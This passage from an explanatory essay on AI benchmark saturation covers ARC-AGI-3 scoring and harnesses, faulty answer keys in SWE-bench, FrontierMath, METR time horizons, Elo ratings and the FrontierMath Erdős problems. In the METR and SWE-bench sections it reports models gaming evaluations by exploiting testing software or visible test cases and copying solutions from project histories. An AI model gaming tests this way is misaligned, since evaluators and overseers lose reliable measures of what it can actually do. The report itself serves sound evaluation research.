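The last column adds up to 6.9 and the weights add up to 15, so the system scores 46%. The cap of 10/15, or about 67%, doesn't change this score.

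The maximum score for a level is probably 115%, although the published accounts disagree. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115%, but the paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a cap of 115% on the level's score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) applies the cap after squaring, in a system built for the competition.

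Scores above 100% on a level can only make up for lower scores on other levels. In a five-level game, a system that earns 115% on each of the first four levels can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% on the game. Under the printed formula, it could take about 68% more.

Whichever rule applies, no game score can exceed 100%. If one system matches the human baseline on every level and another needs only half as many actions, both score 100%, although the second learned with half the experience. A test of learning speed can therefore have a ceiling, just as a mathematics exam can.

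This is a test ceiling, not the task ceiling. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions someone who already knows a level's rules would need to finish it. A newcomer has to use some actions to discover the rules, so the best possible first attempt will usually take more than that minimum, but it could take far fewer than the median person needs. Superhuman learning would show up in the range between the best possible attempt and the median, but the score doesn't record it.

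### Results from March to September 2026

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at the March release, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize changed its scoring in April, which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The table lists the leading scores on the 55 private games used to test companies' models.

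| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own (Standard) | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears twice because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. With the Provider Adapter harness and reasoning effort set to maximum, it scored 98.6%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in this run the model took fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

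Astra therefore needed about half as many actions as the baseline, which is almost exactly the point where the score stops being informative. A later model that needed a quarter as many would score at most 0.1 points higher than Astra's best result.

Frontier models usually either failed to understand a game or, once they did, finished it about as efficiently as people. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. If models keep performing this way, most of the differences between their scores will come from which levels they finish, and counting actions will add less information than the test's designers hoped.

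### What the two harnesses keep

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it decide which written notes to keep between moves. Astra invented a shorthand for these notes, recording, for example, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, the harness compresses the older parts, which is called compaction.

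| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra had access to its earlier reasoning, it did almost as well with no reasoning effort as with the maximum. Under the Standard harness, its score depended heavily on effort, but turning reasoning off gave a better score than setting it to low. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its written reply, which the harness keeps.

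ARC Prize published the 62.7% and 99.9% results for the same model on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a related mistake in many reports, including TNW's own. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

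In July, OpenAI had complained about that 7.8% in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

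In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings that are available to all of a company's customers and were not developed for the benchmark, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

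Even the scores from ARC Prize's own harness may not be comparable. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, part of Claude Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the interface.

The Standard harness is better for measuring how much models have improved since March, because it changes least from one model to another. The Provider Adapter gives a fairer test of whether an AI product can learn a new game as efficiently as a person, because the human testers also remembered their own thoughts between moves.

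### Harnesses built for the games

ARC Prize's objection to special harnesses comes from an experiment before the release. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero either way. ARC Prize concluded that the harness contained a strategy people had worked out, which helped only in games that suited it.

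Zeng and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their own harness, Schema. In Schema, the model writes its theory of a game as a computer program, checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops as soon as a prediction fails. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the score on the public games rose from 58.7% in an ordinary programming harness to 99.2%. The model finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues infer that frontier models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know.

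Schema also improved results on two other sets of unfamiliar games, which makes it harder to dismiss than a list of tricks. But its ARC-AGI-3 results come only from the public games, which its designers could study. ARC Prize never counts public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, and it has released a harness that scores 100% on these games by replaying human solutions.

The format in which a model receives a game may affect its performance as much as its memory does. People see a picture, whereas a model may get the same grid as 4,096 numbers. In a trial by Banwait, Gemini 3.1 Pro received only numbers and failed to finish the first level of ls20 in 200 to 300 actions. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24, close to the human baseline of about 10. This was one trial on one level, so the result is only suggestive. ARC Prize argues that the number format doesn't hold models back,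 because the Duke harness used it successfully. But the harness might have succeeded partly by making the numbers easier to interpret.

### The people behind the 100%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all. ARC Prize's published counts for the 25 public games total 342 attempts, and testers completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten testers who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

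OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This is below the human baseline of 100% because a person who gives up on level 3 gets nothing for the later levels, while the baseline for each level includes only people who finished it. The baseline for the hardest levels therefore comes from the few people who finished them. ARC Prize describes the baseline as reflecting strong but representative performance, though "strong" is more accurate than "representative".

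By OpenAI's estimate, a score far below the maximum can still be close to the average tester's. With its reasoning retained, Sol was 62 points short of full marks on the public games but only about 10 points behind the average tester. We can't use this estimate to judge whether Astra's 62.7% beat an average person, because that score comes from the harder private games.

In April, ARC Prize also changed the baseline from the second-best of about ten players to the median, because an unlucky early choice in at least one level made it impossible to match the best players. At the same time, it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent run.

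Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, and an AI system takes 20. It scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25%, against the second-best player and $(14/20)^2$, or 49%, against the median. Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median could nearly double the score of a system in the middle of the range. ARC Prize says the actual effect was about half a percentage point, which is plausible for the models of the time because they had finished few levels. ARC Prize has not published Astra's score against the original baseline.

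### Squaring, and the cost of thinking

ARC Prize squares the ratio of actions to penalize trying things at random more heavily. Without squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as people would still get half marks. ARC Prize chose this exponent, which doesn't follow from Chollet's formula. Squaring also makes scores easy to misread, because a system that scores 25% on every level is half as efficient as the baseline, not a quarter as efficient.

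A single total also doesn't show whether a system is learning slowly or has stopped making progress. In a five-level game, a system could score 20% by finishing two levels at the human pace and then failing, or by finishing all five with about 2.2 times as many actions as a human. Only the separate level scores would distinguish these very different learners.

The models scored below 1% in March mainly because they failed to finish most levels, rather than because of the squaring. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the baseline number of actions, so every finished level scores at least $(1/5)^2$, or 4%. A model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allow would have scored about 4%, eight times the best result.

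A more basic objection is that the test counts actions but not computation. For a person in the testing centre, thinking takes effort but extra moves carried no penalty, since the $5 bonus was for finishing a game in any number of moves. People will therefore often press a key to see what happens. A language model can consider the same key for thousands of words without any penalty. Part of Astra's lead in actions may therefore come from thinking more before each action rather than learning more from each one.

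ARC Prize chose actions as its measure because they can be counted the same way for people and machines, and because a system that tries everything will need many of them. It also publishes the cost of each run. Astra's run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 and its run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost about $13 per attempted game, plus a $5 bonus for finishing it. If testers finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, that comes to about $35 per finished game. By this measure, people still learned the games for far less money than Astra in September 2026.

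ARC Prize adds that the electricity a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's prices exaggerates the gap, because those prices cover chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity. The ranking still depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for the person and the program learning a card game.

The competition does limit computation. Each system has nine hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet access, to play all the hidden games. Banwait reports a score of 16.53% under these conditions, compared with 1.21% for an earlier prizewinner. The time limit can't explain the whole gap between the 16.53% score and Astra's, since competitors also have to use smaller, freely available models.

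### Practice on similar games

The games measure learning speed only if they are new to the system, and experience with the earlier ARC benchmarks gives reason to doubt that they are. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning the benchmark or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to the correct colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included plenty of ARC material, whether or not Google intended this.

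Keeping the answers secret doesn't stop a company from training a model for the test. The company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. By Chollet's measure, the model has then gained its skill through experience that its score doesn't reflect.

ARC Prize responded by making the private games unlike the public ones. The previous version had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. These changes make targeted practice less useful, but a company could still train on a wide variety of invented games. ARC Prize tries to discount gains from such training, but it can't inspect what a company trained on. There is also a small risk of leaks, because the companies' servers receive the games during testing.

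Astra's results on other games make it less likely that it had merely practised for ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, has games with hidden rules, shown as short strings of letters and symbols rather than coloured grids. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games with a basic harness and maximum reasoning effort. This suggests that its ability carries over to a different format, though it doesn't rule out training on puzzle games in general.

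ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, said there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI yet, according to TNW.

In April, ARC Prize presented the gap between people and AI on these games as proof that AGI had not arrived. It can consistently deny that closing the gap proves AGI has arrived, though a critic might suspect it of changing its standard. A system that could learn anything a person can should do well at simple puzzle games, so failing them is strong evidence that a system lacks this ability. Passing them requires only a small part of what people can learn, so it doesn't show that a system can learn the rest. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which has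 no winning condition for a designer to specify.

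## What a test can show once scores reach the maximum

ARC-AGI-3 can't distinguish between very fast learners because ARC Prize caps the score for each game at 100%. Tests that only mark answers right or wrong have a similar limit, and they become much less informative well before anyone gets full marks.

### Why information vanishes near the top

Suppose two AI systems each answer 200 questions. The first has a true accuracy of 50%, meaning that it would get half of an endless supply of similar questions right. The second has a true accuracy of 75.4%. Their scores on 200 questions will differ somewhat from these figures by luck. The standard error is the typical size of the luck in the difference between two scores. For true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ questions, it is:

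$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 4.7 percentage points. The gap of 25.4 points is 5.4 times as large, and chance almost never produces a gap that big.

Two much better systems can be equally far apart in ability and score 97% and 99%. Statisticians often measure ability by the odds of a right answer. These odds are 1 to 1 for the system with 50% accuracy and about 3 to 1 for the one with 75.4%, a ratio of about three. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.12, so the gap is 1.12 log-odds units. A system with 97% accuracy has odds of about 32 to 1, and multiplying them by the same ratio gives about 99 to 1, or 99% accuracy.

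| True accuracies | Gap in ability (log-odds) | Gap in score | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75.4% | 1.12 | 25.4 points | 4.7 points | 5.4 |
| 97% and 99% | 1.12 | 2 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 |

Near the maximum score, the standard error shrinks, but the gap between systems' scores shrinks much more. A tester would therefore need about 2,900 questions to separate the two better systems as clearly as 200 questions separate the weaker ones.

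Comparing the systems question by question helps only a little. If they get 194 and 198 of 200 questions right and disagree on four, the higher-scoring system is right on all four. Two equally good systems would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The difference could still matter a great deal to a company that processes 10,000 invoices, because at the same error rates one system would make about 300 mistakes and the other about 100.

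A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. A system with a true accuracy of 98.5% gets every question right on a 200-question test about one time in 20, so a perfect score is weak evidence against an accuracy of 98.5% and no evidence against 99.999%.

Small error bars can make a saturated test look precise. Shah (2026), in *SimGuide*, measured whether AI models planned better for a user when the instructions included examples of that user's past decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.094 higher with the examples, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.002 higher. Claude already had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks without the examples, so it had little room to improve. Its scores also varied less, which made the comparison look more sensitive to small effects than it was. Shah therefore recommends checking the number of perfect scores as well as the error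 bars.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a test's answer key lower the highest score a system can get by answering correctly. If 10 of the 200 answers in the key are wrong, a system that gets every question right scores 95%. A system that scores 97% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has this problem. It contains 500 tasks from open-source projects. For each task, the model gets the project's code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed the ones that seemed unfair.

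By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

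The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model's score. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be passable and the real maximum may be slightly higher.

Models could pass some of these tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that was described in the project's later release notes but not required by the task description. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

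OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI found that this benchmark was faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

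If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. Part of the explanation for a score of 80.3% is that some faults make a task too easy. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Even without these tasks, the maximum is about 75%, so models must have passed some tasks whose faults should have stopped them, unless the engineers were too strict.

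There is evidence for both explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found only 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, so a model could score 76–85% without cheating.

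### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". It rejects the definition people sometimes use, that a benchmark is saturated once AI systems match the human baseline, because a test can still separate models that are all better than people. Under the paper's definition, a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score that models seem able to reach. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, five models that all score about 20% may be stuck for now, but a new kind of model could still score higher.

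Their saturation index compares the best model with the fifth best:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}} \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

- $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores.
- $n$ is the number of questions. Using its square root stops a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results.
- $R$ is the gap between the two scores divided by an estimate of its standard error.
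- $S$ is the index. It is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 88%. $R$ is about 0.2 and the index is 0.96, which counts as very high saturation. If the formula used the number of questions, 400, instead of its square root, 20, the index would be 0.44, which counts as moderate.

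Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high (0.7 or more) for 29 of them, and very high (0.9 or more) for 14. The ranking is more reliable than these counts. When they used the full number of questions, the order stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, and some of the 29 may only have stagnated.

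They also compared benchmarks with different designs:

| Design feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No clear difference |
| Questions not built from a template | 46 without, 14 with | No clear difference |
| More than one language | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturation, largely because the multilingual ones are newer |
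| Questions chosen by experts | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Less saturation at similar ages |
| More questions | All 60 | Less saturation |

Four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The result for larger tests comes partly from the index's formula, which gives a lower value when a test has more questions and the scores stay the same. Larger tests do separate models better, as the 200-question example shows, but they don't make a task harder to master.

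The advantage of expert design may also be temporary. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored above 90% on both of its static puzzle sets.

Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, although chance could explain this difference. The second figure is more worrying for test designers because it suggests that a new benchmark has a good chance of saturating within two years.

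Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test designers publish the uncertainty in their scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that a review of 445 articles about benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Harder questions

When a test saturates, its designers usually write a harder one. FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly models can catch up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, created this set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The answers are usually numbers or formulas, so a program can check them.

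When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or 6.25% according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market page. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after releasing it.

| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
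| o4-mini | Original | 6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The scores are not fully comparable because Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026 that fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If the original answer key was wrong for all 19, someone who solved every problem correctly might have scored only 62%. Some of the jump from 38% to 75% may therefore come from the better answer key. The correction can't explain the rise from 75% to 97.6%, because both scores are from the corrected set.

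The test conditions also varied. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* explains that Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website because of technical problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems through the website and six through Epoch AI's own software, for a total of eight different problems.

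OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. The results don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

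With so few problems, even large leads can be uncertain. The scores come from 41 of the 43 corrected problems, and the other two are public. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a lead of about five problems. If we treat the two scores as independent, that is about 1.4 standard errors, the same as the gap between 97% and 99% on 200 questions. Astra missed just one problem, so this set can show almost no improvement by a later model.

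Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* also tried to estimate how far the models of 2025 could get. It counted the problems that any model had solved in any run, which came to 57%, and guessed that with more runs of the same models the total would level off below 70%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of the three easier tiers. The estimate may have been right about the older models, but it was little help in predicting how long the benchmark would remain useful.

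Writing harder questions becomes less practical as models improve. A question that takes a specialist days to solve also takes days to check, and few people can check it. If no human expert can solve a question, its answer key can be reliable only if checking an answer is easier than finding one.

### Measuring tasks in hours

METR's time horizon replaces the percentage with a length of time. METR measures how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people four hours, however long the model itself takes.

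METR's scale of task length has no fixed maximum, because people can always think of longer tasks, but any particular set of tasks has a longest one. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data.

For example, suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, and each doubling of length lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.6. If the model succeeds at 16 of 20 attempts on these tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 79 hours. If it succeeds at 18 of 20, the curve crosses 50% at about 200 hours. Two extra successes more than double the horizon, although the model was never tested on tasks longer than 16 hours.

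METR says that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For example, in June 2026 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

Cheating here means passing a task's automatic checks without doing the work as intended. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an earlier METR report of models that exploited the testing software or the test cases they could see. Counting such an attempt as a success rather than a failure raises the horizon. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task as intended. When a model is near the top of the task set, a few of these decisions can change the horizon from less than two working days to almost seven working weeks.

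METR could add longer tasks, but it would need people to complete them. A single 270-hour task takes one person nearly seven weeks, and a reliable estimate requires several people and many tasks. Even with more money, METR couldn't include a task that no person can finish, because it has no human completion time. This makes the time horizon more suitable for AGI than for ASI.

### Linking tests on one scale

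Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models from different years even if they never took the same test. Each model gets a capability $C$, and each benchmark gets a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$. The expected score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose $a$ is 1 for two tests. An old model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Under the formula, its capability is one unit above the first test's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the hard test is two units harder. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 88%, which puts it two units above that test's difficulty. It is therefore three units ahead of the old model and four units above the easy test's difficulty, so we'd expect it to score 98%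 on the easy test.

The old model links the two tests because it took both. If no model had taken both, we couldn't tell whether the new model was better or its test was easier. The scale can therefore continue as tests saturate, provided that harder tests arrive while some models still get middling scores on both old and new ones. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The FrontierMath scores for the same period also show rapid progress, but they now have no room left to rise.

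The index is still only as informative as its hardest tests. If the best models get nearly everything right on all of them, their positions on the index depend on a few questions. Faulty answer keys can also distort the scale. If errors in the key limit a perfect system to 84% on a test, the simple formula counts the missing 16% as a lack of capability and places the strongest models too low.

The index can also hide a loss in one ability behind a gain in another, as an average over cognitive domains can, and its units have no meaning outside the scale. We can't tell from a score of 167 whether Astra exceeds the best humans, because most of the people we want to compare it with have never taken the tests.

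### Playing systems against each other

Head-to-head ratings avoid a fixed list of questions by making another player the test. In the Elo system, which chess organizations use, the expected share of the points for player A against player B is:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings can each expect half the points, and a player rated 400 higher can expect 91%. Ratings have no built-in maximum, so they can rank programs that no human can beat.

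But a player needs strong opponents to get an accurate rating. If two players each win 50 of 100 games against each other, the standard error of the difference in their ratings is about 35 points. If one wins 99, the standard error is about 175 points. The 200-question test has the same problem when nearly all the answers are right.

If one player wins every game, the results set only a minimum for the difference in rating. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol is good evidence of a lead of at least 600 points. The lead could also have been 2,000 points, and DeepMind couldn't have told from those 100 games. To measure the lead, DeepMind needed opponents whose strength was between that of the two programs or close to that of the stronger one.

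The games also have to be decisive. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game because they are at the task ceiling, so they get equal ratings. The best chess programs also draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so tournament organizers often have them start from unbalanced positions and play each one from both sides. A slightly better program then has a chance to win with the stronger side and draw with the weaker one. This reveals differences that ordinary games would not, but it also changes the task a little.

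A head-to-head rating depends on which opponents a system has faced, so a high rating doesn't rule out a serious weakness. KataGo had a superhuman record at Go before Kellin Pelrine learned how to beat it. These ratings also need a rule for who wins. Chess has one, but ratings of essays or advice depend on somebody's preference.

### Problems nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems can measure ability beyond that of the best humans without an opponent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced 68 such problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including 652 that were still open. Bloom chose the 68 that he thought were most important and difficult. He guessed that AI had solved only three to five problems of this standard by August 2026.

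The AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This means nobody has to know the answer in advance, though each problem must be translated into Lean correctly. Volunteers and researchers had already translated 50 of the problems for a Google project, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18.

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

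These results show that a test can also lose information near the bottom of its scale. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would have solved both about half the time. So we can't use these scores alone to conclude that Astra is better than the others or to rank the four models that scored zero.

Repeated attempts give a clearer picture of Astra. With larger budgets and different software, it solved five of the 68 problems at least once:

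| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so those two results were not luck. Every success on the other three problems cost more than $300, so the 3% score depends partly on the budget Epoch AI chose. Astra also made 172 attempts at other problems without solving any. In total, the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, although each successful attempt cost far less.

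This difference illustrates a common problem with announcements that AI has solved an open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list five weaknesses in such evidence, four of which come from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao:

- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts.
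- Mathematicians may have guided the system.
- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature.
- Nobody has tried the same problems with other models under the same conditions.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises the last point about a famous example. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. A mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, already on sale, to reproduce the result. If the older model could have found the disproof unaided, the discovery was still new mathematics, but it wasn't evidence that the newer model was more capable. The reproduction doesn't fully settle whether the older model could have done so, because knowing that a conjecture is false may help someone guide a model towards the disproof.

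FrontierMath Erdős fixes the problems, the budget and the software in advance, which deals with most of these weaknesses, but its reliance on Lean creates another. OpenAI's disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to formalize a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model could therefore make a great discovery and still score zero because the budget ran out before it finished translating the proof into Lean.

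Solutions will also end up in training data, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems that people or machines had solved before a model's training ended. The test will therefore shrink as they solve more problems.

Solving open problems is some of the best evidence that a system can do what people have not done. It is weaker evidence that the system can do what people could not, because mathematicians may have spent little time on a problem or assumed the wrong answer. Few fields besides mathematics have so many open problems whose solutions a computer can check. A system that solved all 68 problems would be an extraordinary mathematician, but we still wouldn't know whether it could run a company.

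### Cost and time at the same score

When two systems both reach the maximum score, a tester can compare how much each cost to run. If two models score 98% on a test, one for $500 and the other for $5, the second could do the job 100 times for the same money. The tester can also compare how long each system took, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses.

Cost remains a useful measure after scores stop changing because it can keep falling. ARC Prize already publishes the cost of every ARC-AGI-3 run beside the score. Prices can be misleading, though, because a company can halve its price without changing the model, and it may charge less than the computation costs to attract customers. Measuring computation or energy would be better, but companies rarely publish those figures.

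Costs also vary between runs. Astra's most expensive solution to problem 74 cost almost six times as much as its cheapest, so a tester needs several runs to decide which of two models is more efficient. Both models also have to reach the same score. If one gets 98% for $500 and the other gets 90% for $5, the tester must decide how much the extra 8 points are worth.

This comparison suits the view that intelligence is learning speed, as long as the skill is new to the system. If intelligence is performance instead, a cheaper system is more useful but not necessarily more capable. A pocket calculator adds up columns for much less money than an accountant, but that doesn't show whether it can do anything the accountant can't.

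### Judging how models solve easy problems

Two models that get a question right may solve it in very different ways. One might go straight to the fault in a program, while the other tries nine useless repairs first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) investigates whether these differences can predict how well the models would do on harder questions.

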